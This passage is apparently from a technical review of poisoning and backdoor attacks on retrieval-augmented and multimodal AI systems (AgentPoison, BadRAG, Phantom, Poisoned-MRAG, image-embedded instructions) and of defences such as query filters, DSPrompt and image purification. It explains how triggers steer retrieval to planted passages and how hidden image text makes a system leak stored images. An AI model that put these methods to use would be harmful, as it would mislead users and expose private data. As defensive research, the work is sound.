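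A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, and even documents picked at random caused many. A different retriever reduced the number of changes but didn't eliminate them. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer lowered the rate by only about half a percentage point. Telling the five guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changes for three of them, but for four of the five, a larger proportion of the changes were for the worse.

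A simpler remedy is to run the guard on the user's question before the system adds any documents. This avoids the problem entirely for harmful requests but leaves the retrieved text unchecked, so the operator would need a separate filter for poisoned passages. Guards that check finished answers can't avoid the problem so easily, because whether an answer is acceptable may depend on its sources. Adding the documents to these guards' input changed their verdicts on 8.4% of answers, and 64% of the 150 changes the researchers examined by hand were for the worse.

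Because all the documents were harmless, the study doesn't show how a guard judges an innocent question that arrives with a poisoned passage. The design of *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions, could be used to study this. Each model receives the same request without documents, with an unsafe document, with a safe document on the same topic, and with a random safe document. The benchmark supplies the documents directly because a poor retriever might miss the unsafe one and make the model look safer than it is.

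### Triggers that move the query

A guard model is unlikely to detect a trigger, because a triggered query need not contain a harmful request. Whether any other filter can detect the trigger depends mainly on how the attacker chose it. Four attacks from 2024 illustrate the main possibilities.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on three agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. These agents look up similar past cases and use them as examples. The attacker planted 20 false examples among the 23,000 past driving situations used by an agent that drove a simulated car, 4 among the 10,000 Wikipedia passages used by a question-answering agent, and 2 among the 700 past tasks used by an agent that managed hospital records. If a query contained the trigger, a sequence of two to six tokens, the agent would retrieve the false examples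 and might copy the action in them, such as a sudden stop.

On average, the agent retrieved only poisoned passages for 81.2% of triggered queries. Filters that rely on most of the retrieved passages being clean would therefore usually fail when the trigger is present. On average, the attack had its intended effect in 62.6% of tests and reduced accuracy on queries without the trigger by only 0.74%.

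The attack changes where a query lies in the embedding space. The attacker looks for a trigger that moves any query far from the usual clusters and puts all triggered queries close together. The planted examples contain the same trigger, so they lie in the same remote region and become the nearest neighbours of every triggered query. Queries without the trigger stay where they were and retrieve ordinary examples.

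Triggered queries should be unusually easy for an outlier filter to find, because the attacker maximises their average distance from the centres of ordinary clusters. A filter based on k-means centres measures nearly the same thing. Chen and colleagues did not test such a filter, but they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, and the triggered examples formed a tight group apart from the rest. An ordinary projection can't create a gap that doesn't exist in the full space.

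An attacker could try to evade the filter by choosing a trigger that keeps queries closer to ordinary ones, but the attack would work less often. When Chen and colleagues no longer aimed to move queries away from the ordinary clusters, the share of triggered queries that retrieved only poisoned examples fell from 80% to 57% for the driving agent, from 66% to 26% for the question-answering agent and from 99% to 66% for the hospital agent. The attack would still be dangerous at those rates, and nobody has measured how unusual the queries from this weaker version would look.

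Filtering queries also has an advantage over filtering the store. The planted examples are close together, so a local density test on the store might miss them, as it would miss the group of three planted images near the coffee mugs. A triggered query arrives alone, so the operator can compare it with thousands of past queries that are nearly all clean. This probably works better for a driving agent, whose queries all describe road situations in a similar format, than for a general assistant, which receives so many unusual queries that an outlier filter could produce many false alarms.

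An ordinary user is unlikely to type an artificial trigger by chance, so the attacker must also write the query or control some text that the agent copies into it. This requirement limits the attack and gives an operator who finds a suspicious string a way to trace its source.

### What perplexity filters and rephrasing achieved

Perplexity filters are a more common defence against strange text in a query. For a query of T tokens, where a language model gives token i the probability pᵢ after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity is

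exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is averaged over the whole query, so one odd word may have little effect. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If one of them is a strange word with a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity only doubles to 20.

*AgentPoison* also selects triggers that read fairly naturally. For the driving agent, this reduced the average perplexity of triggered queries from 36.6 to 14.8, and their perplexities overlapped with those of ordinary queries. For the hospital agent, the average fell from 955 to 505. The right threshold seems to depend on the application, since a limit of 100 would accept almost any driving query but reject most triggered hospital queries and perhaps many ordinary ones.

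Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on two of the agents. They also tested rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites the whole query before the agent uses it. For comparison, they ran two older attacks: GCG, which tends to produce garbled text, and BadChain, which doesn't optimise its trigger for retrieval. The table shows how often each attack still achieved its final goal.

| Agent and defence | AgentPoison | BadChain | GCG |
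|---|---|---|---|
| Driving agent, perplexity filter | 47.2% | 43.0% | 4.6% |
| Driving agent, rephrasing | 50.0% | 36.9% | 13.2% |
| Question-answering agent, perplexity filter | 61.2% | 42.0% | 24.0% |
| Question-answering agent, rephrasing | 62.0% | 36.0% | 28.0% |

Neither defence came close to stopping AgentPoison. Its average success rate without a defence was 62.6%, but that average covers more agents and models than the table does, so it is only a rough baseline for judging how much the defences helped. The low figures for GCG are consistent with a perplexity filter working well on garbled text, although GCG was also a weaker attack without a defence. Success rates don't show how many ordinary queries the filter rejected.

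Rephrasing fails because the text keeps its meaning, so its embedding changes little. Rewording failed against Edemacu and Shokri's false captions for the same reason. In a separate test, a language model reworded just the trigger, and the agents still retrieved only poisoned examples for 66% to 88% of the queries. For the driving agent, inserting three random letters into the trigger weakened the attack more than rewording it did, reducing that share to 47%.

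### Triggers that users type anyway

An attacker can also choose as a trigger a word or topic that people already ask about. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used triggers such as Donald Trump's name, or a group of terms connected with the Republican Party. Its planted passages are similar to queries containing the trigger and dissimilar to other queries, so a question about Trump's immigration policy retrieves the planted passage, while the same question about Biden's policy retrieves ordinary ones.

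With ten planted passages, or 0.04% of the collection, triggered queries retrieved a planted passage 98.2% of the time. One version of the attack raised GPT-4's refusal rate on the targeted queries from 0.01% to 74.6%. Another biased its answers, raising the share of negative responses from 0.22% to 72%.

*Phantom* (2024) shows that a single common word is enough to trigger an attack. In tests on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the triggers were "nfl", "olympics", "basketball" and "disney". The attack made the model refuse to answer 93.3% to 96.0% of the time and express a biased opinion 62.7% to 90.0% of the time. *TrojanRAG* (2024) combines several backdoors in one system, for use in different situations. In some, the attacker sends the query, and in others an ordinary user does.

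A perplexity filter can't detect these triggers, because the queries are ordinary sentences. Rephrasing a query doesn't remove the trigger, because the topic stays the same. An outlier filter would treat a question about the Olympics as normal if people often ask about them.

The limit applies to any filter that looks only at queries. Suppose one query in a thousand mentions the Olympics, and an attacker plants a passage for this word. People keep asking the same questions, so the queries have the same distribution with and without the attack. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 0, and no representation of the queries can help the filter detect the attack.

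A defender who knew the trigger word could identify every affected query without error by searching for it. The information that separates these queries from others is in the retrieval store rather than in the queries themselves. Once the operator knows the word, finding and removing the planted passage makes more sense than blocking the topic, because every user who asks about the topic is legitimate.

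The operator could look for such passages by running test queries. In an unpoisoned store, questions about a politician's education, election results and immigration policy return different passages, but a passage planted with the methods of *BadRAG* ranks highly for all of them. The operator could insert each of 1,000 common names and topics into 20 varied questions and check whether the same passage keeps appearing across the 20. These 20,000 searches are a modest amount of work for a retriever. General articles about the topic would also appear often, so a person or another filter would still have to examine the results.

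Filters that examine wording may also help. Xue and colleagues build their passages by replacing tokens one at a time to adjust the similarity, which can easily leave unnatural text. GMTP looks for such text by checking the tokens that most influence retrieval. It runs after retrieval and judges the passage, so the query can be ordinary.

*AgentPoison* therefore leaves evidence in the query, and *BadRAG* in the planted passage. *AgentPoison* uses a trigger that creates its own region of the embedding space, which makes retrieval reliable without affecting other queries but also makes the triggered query conspicuous. *BadRAG* uses a common word, so the query is inconspicuous, but the planted passage has to be close to many different questions at once and compete with legitimate passages on the same subject.

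### Queries that contain images

Some systems accept an image along with the question, which gives an attacker another place to put text. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) used text in images to copy pictures from a private store. The system they attacked retrieves the stored image most similar to the one the user submits and generates a new image from both. The written part of each query was harmless, but the submitted image contained a faint written instruction to reproduce the retrieved image.

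A filter that reads only the written part of the query never processes an instruction placed in the image. Moving the instruction there made the attack only slightly less effective. In 500 queries to each of three stores, the attack recovered 585 different images with the instruction in the image and 607 with it in the written prompt. Both counts rely on automatic similarity measures and include some false matches. Jica and colleagues didn't run a filter against either version, so the experiment doesn't show that a particular filter would miss the instruction.

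The obvious countermeasure is to extract any text from the image with character recognition and pass it to the same classifier that checks the written prompt. Jica and colleagues expect that this would very likely stop their current attack, because the instruction is in plain English. But they argue that the method becomes less useful the more text legitimate images contain. A radiology scan has perhaps a few labels, but every image sent to a document assistant is a page of text, so they say a screen for instructions would flag all the assistant's normal traffic.

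That is probably too pessimistic, since the classifier looks for instructions to a model and not for text in general. The simpler rule of flagging any text, which one of the AQUA tests used, does have this problem. Still, more text gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a passage with probability p, and an image contains n passages whose errors are independent, the false positive rate for the image is

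1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, the rate is 0.1% for an image with one passage, 4.9% for a document with 50 passages and 18% for one with 200. To lower the rate, the operator would have to make the classifier stricter about what counts as an instruction, and it would then miss more attacks. Business documents also contain many real instructions, such as a request to sign and return a form, which could raise p.

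Character recognition can't detect an instruction encoded as an optimised pixel pattern instead of letters. An attacker normally needs access to the model's internals to create such a pattern, which the attacker in this study did not have. For faint text, an operator could also reduce the number of colour levels in the submitted image, as feature squeezing does. Nobody has tested this defence against the attack, but it might erase pale lettering and leave black print readable. An attacker could respond by making the letters darker.

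A defender can also look for signs of an attack in the sequence of queries, without reading the instruction. The attacker makes each new query by blending two pictures, which leaves visible ghost images, and the queries move steadily through the embedding space instead of staying near one person's interests. Jica and colleagues propose monitoring for both signs and limiting the number of queries per user. In their experiments, the last 500 of 2,500 queries found only a fifth to a third as many new images as the first 500. Because the early queries find the most, limiting an attacker to 500 queries instead of 2,500 would reduce the number of images reached by less than four fifths. An attacker with several accounts could also divide the queries among them.

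## Changing the retriever or the pipeline instead of removing entries

An operator can also leave every entry in the store and try to stop the poisoned ones from ranking highly or affecting the answer. The operator can train the encoder to score poisoned entries lower, clean images before encoding them, change the retrieval method, or let the system ignore evidence that looks unreliable. These methods can still cause the same harm as a false alarm in filtering, because a clean entry that no longer ranks highly is as useless as a deleted one.

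### Training an encoder against a simulated attacker

DSPrompt, a method by Liu and colleagues, targets attacks that change an image's pixels very slightly to bring its embedding closer to a question's. Clean entries score highly because their content is relevant, but these poisoned entries do so because the encoder is very sensitive to certain tiny changes. DSPrompt tries to reduce that sensitivity without retraining the whole encoder.

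Liu and colleagues insert a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, into every layer of the image encoder and the text encoder. Training changes only these vectors and leaves the encoders' own parameters frozen. The vectors interact with the layer's representation of the image or text, and the encoder discards them before the next layer. Later layers get more vectors because most of the matching between images and text happens there. In a 12-layer encoder, layers 1 to 4 would get one vector each, layers 5 to 8 two each, and layers 9 to 12 four each, for a total of 28. The prompts add less than 1% to the number of parameters.

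Training pits the prompts against a simulated attacker:

1. The algorithm takes a question and the clean entry that the original encoder ranks first for it.
2. The attacker picks the misleading caption that the current encoder scores as most similar to the question.
3. The attacker adjusts the pixels of an ordinary image in 20 small steps to raise the similarity further, changing no pixel value by more than 5% of the full range.
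4. The algorithm adjusts the prompts to raise the clean entry's score and lower the poisoned one's.
5. The attacker starts again with the updated encoder.

The main term in the training objective is

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the clean entry's similarity to the question, the sum runs over the poisoned entries and the clean entries for other questions, and τ is 0.07. With one poisoned competitor at 0.68 and the clean entry at 0.67, the loss is 0.77. If the two scores move to 0.53 and 0.64, it falls to 0.19.

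A second term compares each entry with several questions and discourages entries that are similar to almost all of them. The third keeps clean embeddings near their original positions by penalising the squared distance between the new and original embeddings of each question and clean entry. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so an embedding whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.95 adds 0.1 to the penalty.

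### How far the scores separate

The similarities in that example are the averages that Liu and colleagues measured on Places365, a collection of photographs of different kinds of places. Training lowered the mean similarity to the query from 0.68 to 0.53 for poisoned entries and from 0.67 to 0.64 for clean ones.

How well a filter could use this difference depends on how much the scores vary. For illustration only, we can assume the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05.

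| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an FPR of 5% | Flag scores above 0.752 | Flag scores below 0.558 |
| Poisoned entries flagged (TPR) | 7% | 71% |

Under the same assumption, the total variation distance between the two groups of scores rises from 0.08 to 0.73. Encoding can't increase the distance between the raw entries, so the rise means that the trained encoder preserves more of the difference already present in them.

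However, DSPrompt works without a threshold, as long as poisoned entries rank below clean ones for the same question. Before training, the poisoned entry ranked first for 82.3% of the questions even though the two mean scores were almost equal. This is possible if both scores rise and fall together from one question to the next and the poisoned entry usually scores slightly higher. A filter with a single threshold for all questions would miss that small difference.

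### Results against RoCLIP

Liu and colleagues compared DSPrompt with RoCLIP, originally a method for training CLIP on data that may contain poison. RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption from a pool instead of relying on the caption it came with. In retrieval, this separates a poisoned image from its caption if another caption fits the image better. They tested both methods against the version of PoisonedEye that targets whole classes of questions, the global attack of Ha and colleagues, and Poisoned-MRAG, a "clean-label" attack in which the caption fits the picture and faint pixel changes raise the entry's rank.

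| Attack and dataset | Poison ranked first: no defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt | ASR: no defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 82.30% | 25.75% | 6.71% | 81.15% | 26.03% | 6.66% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 71.40% | 57.56% | 4.40% | 62.67% | 32.30% | 4.40% |
| Global attack, WebQA | 73.00% | 67.00% | 0.28% | 87.00% | 38.00% | 0.64% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, InfoSeek | 100.00% | 83.00% | 18.00% | 60.00% | 58.00% | 12.00% |

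DSPrompt did much better than RoCLIP in every row. Liu and colleagues write that the share of questions for which a poisoned entry ranked first fell to single digits on all four datasets, but it was still 18% on InfoSeek, which has questions about pictures. That 18% is nine of only 50 targets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%.

They also counted how often the defended system, while under attack, gave the same answer as an unpoisoned system with no defence. On Places365, the answers matched for 93.2% of the questions and the attack succeeded on 6.7%. That covers nearly all the questions, so DSPrompt had few side effects there. On WebQA, the answers matched for only 80.2% and the attack succeeded on 0.6%, so at least 19% of the questions got some other answer. The system retrieved poison for fewer than 1% of the WebQA questions, so most of these changes must come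 from the altered encoder or from randomness in the VLM. The retrieved entries were also less relevant. Their total similarity to the question, measured with the original encoder, was 30% lower than without the defence. Some of the new answers may be just as good, but the paper's description of retrieval with DSPrompt as "near-lossless" doesn't fit this dataset.

An average query on Places365 took 6.7 seconds with DSPrompt, 11.1 with RoCLIP and 3.6 with no defence. Liu and colleagues attribute DSPrompt's extra time over no defence to running the encoder with its prompts. The increase is surprisingly large for a few added vectors, since an operator can encode the whole store in advance and then encode only the query.

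In another test, with up to ten poisoned entries instead of one, the attack success rate against DSPrompt stayed at 6.7%. But the additional entries hardly helped the attacker in the undefended system either, where the rate rose from 81.2% to 82.8%. The test therefore doesn't show how well DSPrompt would work against an attacker who can use ten entries effectively.

### The test attacks targeted the original encoder

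For the tests, Liu and colleagues generated the poison with each attack's original procedure. They consider this the hardest test because they chose a stronger version of PoisonedEye, which makes the image more similar to its own caption. That version was designed to counter RoCLIP, not DSPrompt. They do not report re-optimising any attack after training the prompts. The simulated attacker adapted to the prompts at every step of training, but made only 20 adjustments per image, compared with 100 to 500 in the test attacks.

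Poison made for one encoder often fails on another, even if the second wasn't trained to resist it. *One Pic is All it Takes* altered document pages to fool one pair of models, then tested them on systems with different models. The other retrievers never returned the altered pages in their top five results. Some of DSPrompt's success may therefore come from changing the encoder at all. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the third training term keeps the new encoder close to the old one. A useful control would be an encoder altered by a similar amount for an unrelated purpose.

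The global attack was also not entirely new to the trained encoder. Liu and colleagues call it unseen because their simulated attacker never optimises one image for many questions, but their training pool includes a caption that describes the image as always relevant, much like the caption in the attack by Ha and colleagues. An entry's embedding combines its picture and caption, so the text encoder may have learned to give this wording a low score.

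The experiment roughly matches a deployment in which the operator keeps the trained prompts secret. An attacker who obtained the prompts could optimise poison against the actual encoder, and nobody has measured how often that would work.

### Tiny changes and visible ones

A simple approximation shows what a less sensitive encoder can and can't do. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the similarity score changes with pixel value i. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, the largest possible increase in the score is about

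gain ≈ ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

A typical CLIP input image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 150,528 values. If ε is 0.05 and the average size of gᵢ is only 0.00004, the gain is about 0.30, which can easily move an irrelevant image to the top of the ranking. An encoder with a tenth of that sensitivity would limit the gain to 0.03.

Making the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes removes the similarity those changes added, but not the similarity the entry already had from its visible content and caption. In the Poisoned-MRAG test, the pixel changes raised the average similarity between poisoned entries and their questions from 0.78 to 0.97. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the clean entries scored about 0.80. Even if the encoder ignored the pixel changes completely, many of these poisoned entries would still score only slightly below the clean ones, and sometimes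 above them. This may be why DSPrompt was least effective against this attack.

The edited photographs in Vis-Poison don't need any gain in score, because they show the same subjects as the originals. An encoder that scored the picture of Rembrandt with a sword low would probably score the genuine painting low too, unless it had learned something specific about the sword.

The tests of DSPrompt couldn't have revealed this weakness because the tested system passed the VLM only the captions of the retrieved entries. A false detail in a stored picture therefore couldn't have affected the answer.

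### Purifying images before encoding them

An operator can also try to remove the attacker's pixel changes from an image. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) tested this on the encoder ImageBind, using photographs altered imperceptibly to match an unrelated text, such as "a man in a prison cell". They passed each photograph through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This removes much of the fine pattern the attacker added. The table compares the VAE with simpler ways of processing the altered images.

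| Processing | Similarity to the original image | Similarity to the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| JPEG compression | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Blurring | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random colour changes | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The second column matters most for a retriever because a high value there would make the altered image rank highly. The unaltered photographs averaged 0.09 in that column, so ordinary JPEG compression removed nearly all of the attacker's gain, and the VAE did no better.

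The VAE's advantage appeared in a later step, in which another model generated a new picture from the embedding and a classifier identified its subject. Because the VAE adds random noise to the compressed image, each run gives a slightly different result. Akbarian and colleagues ran it ten times per image and took a majority vote among the classifier's predictions. This gave the correct class for 43% of the altered images, compared with 22% for the VAE without voting and 25% for JPEG compression. A retriever has no class labels to vote on, but it could search with each version and combine the rankings. The study didn't test this.

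The study included an adaptive attacker, who had access to the VAE and optimised the image through it. Without the VAE, the attack usually reached a similarity of 0.8 to the target text within 1,000 steps. With it, no attempt reached 0.8 in 3,000 steps, and most ended below 0.19. Akbarian and colleagues explain that the VAE disrupts the gradients, which the attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. The result is encouraging, but disrupted gradients can make an attack fail even when a successful image exists, and an attacker might find that image with a search that doesn't rely on them.

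If an operator purified a copy of each image for the retriever and kept the original for the VLM, the VLM would lose no detail. The retriever would still lose a little, because the embeddings of unaltered images had a similarity to their original embeddings of 0.93 after the VAE and 0.91 after JPEG compression. The experiment had no knowledge base, so it doesn't show how this would affect the ranking of clean entries.

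Image purification had only a limited effect in tests against the Poisoned-MRAG attack. Each planted entry also has a caption that helps it rank highly, and purifying the image doesn't change the caption.

### Rewording, removing duplicates and retrieving differently

Poisoned-MRAG also tested paraphrasing the question and removing duplicate entries, again with limited success. As with the false captions in MM-MEPA, a paraphrase barely changes the question's embedding. Removing duplicates works only against an attacker who plants copies, and even then one copy remains. Retrieving by image alone had a larger effect, cutting the ASR from 0.95 to 0.60, probably because the planted captions no longer improved the ranking. It also made the system much less accurate, since legitimate captions no longer helped either.

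Ignoring captions is not an option for stores of document pages, which have none. *One Pic is All it Takes* tested systems that keep a screenshot of each page and pass the best match to a VLM. The attacker altered one page so that it would rank first for a chosen question (the targeted attack) or for every question (the universal attack). The altered page was also meant to make the VLM give a fixed reply. In the tests of defences, the attacker had full access to the retriever and the VLM.

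Paraphrasing the questions almost never affected retrieval. The one clear exception was the targeted attack on ColPali, a retriever designed for document pages, where the altered page ranked first in one of five runs, down from three of five without paraphrasing.

Retrieving five pages instead of one worked better. The researchers measured how similar the VLM's reply was to the attacker's intended reply, where 1 means identical. With CLIP as the retriever, the universal attack scored 0.93 when the system retrieved one page and −0.02 when it retrieved five. An attacker who prepared the page for a set of five raised the score to 0.54. The researchers conclude that retrieving more pages doesn't guarantee robustness. That is true for CLIP, but with the two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, even the adapted attacks averaged no more than 0.02 with five pages retrieved.

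In Vis-Poison, by contrast, retrieving two extra images helped only a little, because a visible detail such as a sword in Rembrandt's hand is just as clear beside other pictures. Extra pages can disrupt the other attack because its altered page carries a pixel pattern that the attacker tuned to a particular context.

The third defence used another VLM as a judge to check whether the retrieved pages and the answer were relevant to the question, and whether the pages supported the answer. Two of the three judges gave attacked answers average scores of 0.03 or less out of 1 on every check. When the attacker also optimised the page to fool a particular judge, that judge's average scores rose to between 0.79 and 1.00, while the other judges' scores hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a judge can't improve robustness, but their results suggest that one can help if the attacker doesn't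 know which model it is. The main results give no scores for answers based on clean pages, so they don't show how often a judge would wrongly reject such answers.

The choice of retriever made the biggest difference to the universal attack. The altered page ranked first for 90% to 98% of the questions with CLIP and for none with ColPali or GME. The newer retrievers also performed better without an attack, ranking a relevant page first for 67% and 58% of the questions, compared with 21% for CLIP.

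The researchers link this resistance to the modality gap, which is clear in CLIP and very small in the other two. ColPali also compares questions and pages differently. It finds the best-matching part of the page for each word or word fragment in the question and adds up the similarities. When the researchers replaced the best match with the average match, the altered page ranked first for 25% of the questions. A page probably needs a good match for most of the words in a question to rank highly under the original rule, and no single page can do that for every question.

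Targeted attacks still worked on the newer retrievers. The altered page ranked first in 40% to 60% of runs with ColPali and in 60% to 80% with GME. It ranked in the top five in at least 80% of runs with either retriever.

IRAG, a defence from the ACM Web Conference 2026, compares several retrieved entries instead of relying on one. According to Liu and colleagues, it checks whether images and texts match and separates hazardous entries from the others. They object that it needs several redundant entries for each question, and a store may have only one.

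### Choosing which evidence to trust

When the store can't supply a second reference, the model's own knowledge may still provide a check. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) proposes source-aware trust resolution, which generates three answers to each question: one from the model's own knowledge, one that also uses the retrieved text, and one that uses the text and an image. A language model then receives the answers, the text and a description of the image, but not the image itself, and rates how reliable the text is. If the rating is "conflicting", "suspicious" or "weak", the system falls back on the first answer. Otherwise it normally follows the language model's choice between the other two.

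They tested this on QIMG-7, a set of 110 factual questions. Each question has a clean and a polluted version of the text, one clean image, and seven polluted images with manipulations ranging from false captions to edited scenes, for 16 text-image combinations. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against trusted evidence. The table shows the average scores with GPT-4o mini, including those for a simpler method that rates only the text and uses the text-based answer if the rating is good.

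| Method | Clean text | Polluted text |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 |
| Simple text check | 0.836 | 0.765 |
| Source-aware selection | 0.881 | 0.751 |

The selector protects the system mostly by ignoring the retrieved text. It fell back on the model's own knowledge in 98.9% of cases with polluted text. With clean text, it chose the text-based answer 74.9% of the time, so its false positive rate was at most 25.1%. The simple check fell back in every polluted case, but it seems to have had more false positives. If these were spread evenly over the questions, its score of 0.836 implies that it rejected clean text about 55% of the time. Averaged over clean and polluted text, the selector's lead over the simple check was 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

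Half of the cases in this test had polluted text, which is far more than most operators would expect. If a share π of questions retrieves polluted text, the average scores are

text and image: 0.908 − 0.418π

source-aware selection: 0.881 − 0.130π

The two are equal when π is about 0.094. Below that, the selector makes the average answer slightly worse. An operator might accept this where a false answer could be dangerous, but the selector also needs three more model calls per question than a system that generates a single answer.

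As with TrustRAG's second stage, falling back works only when the model knows the subject, and most of the subjects here are public. The method also depends on the model that rates the text. With Llama 3.2, the score for polluted text fell from 0.376 without the selector to 0.255 with it. With Qwen2.5-VL, the score for polluted text rose from 0.287 to 0.607, but the score for clean text fell from 0.845 to 0.611. All of these models are old and fairly weak by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may judge evidence better.

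The polluted images had little effect. With clean text, they changed the average score by at most 2.6 points for any method that used images, whereas polluted text with a clean image lowered it by 9.3 to 42.4 points. The retrieved text usually contained the answer, and the system did slightly better without the images. Eletter and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to questions that depend mainly on text. For a question about what Rembrandt is holding, the selector would have to judge the edited painting from a description alone, which may not mention his hands.
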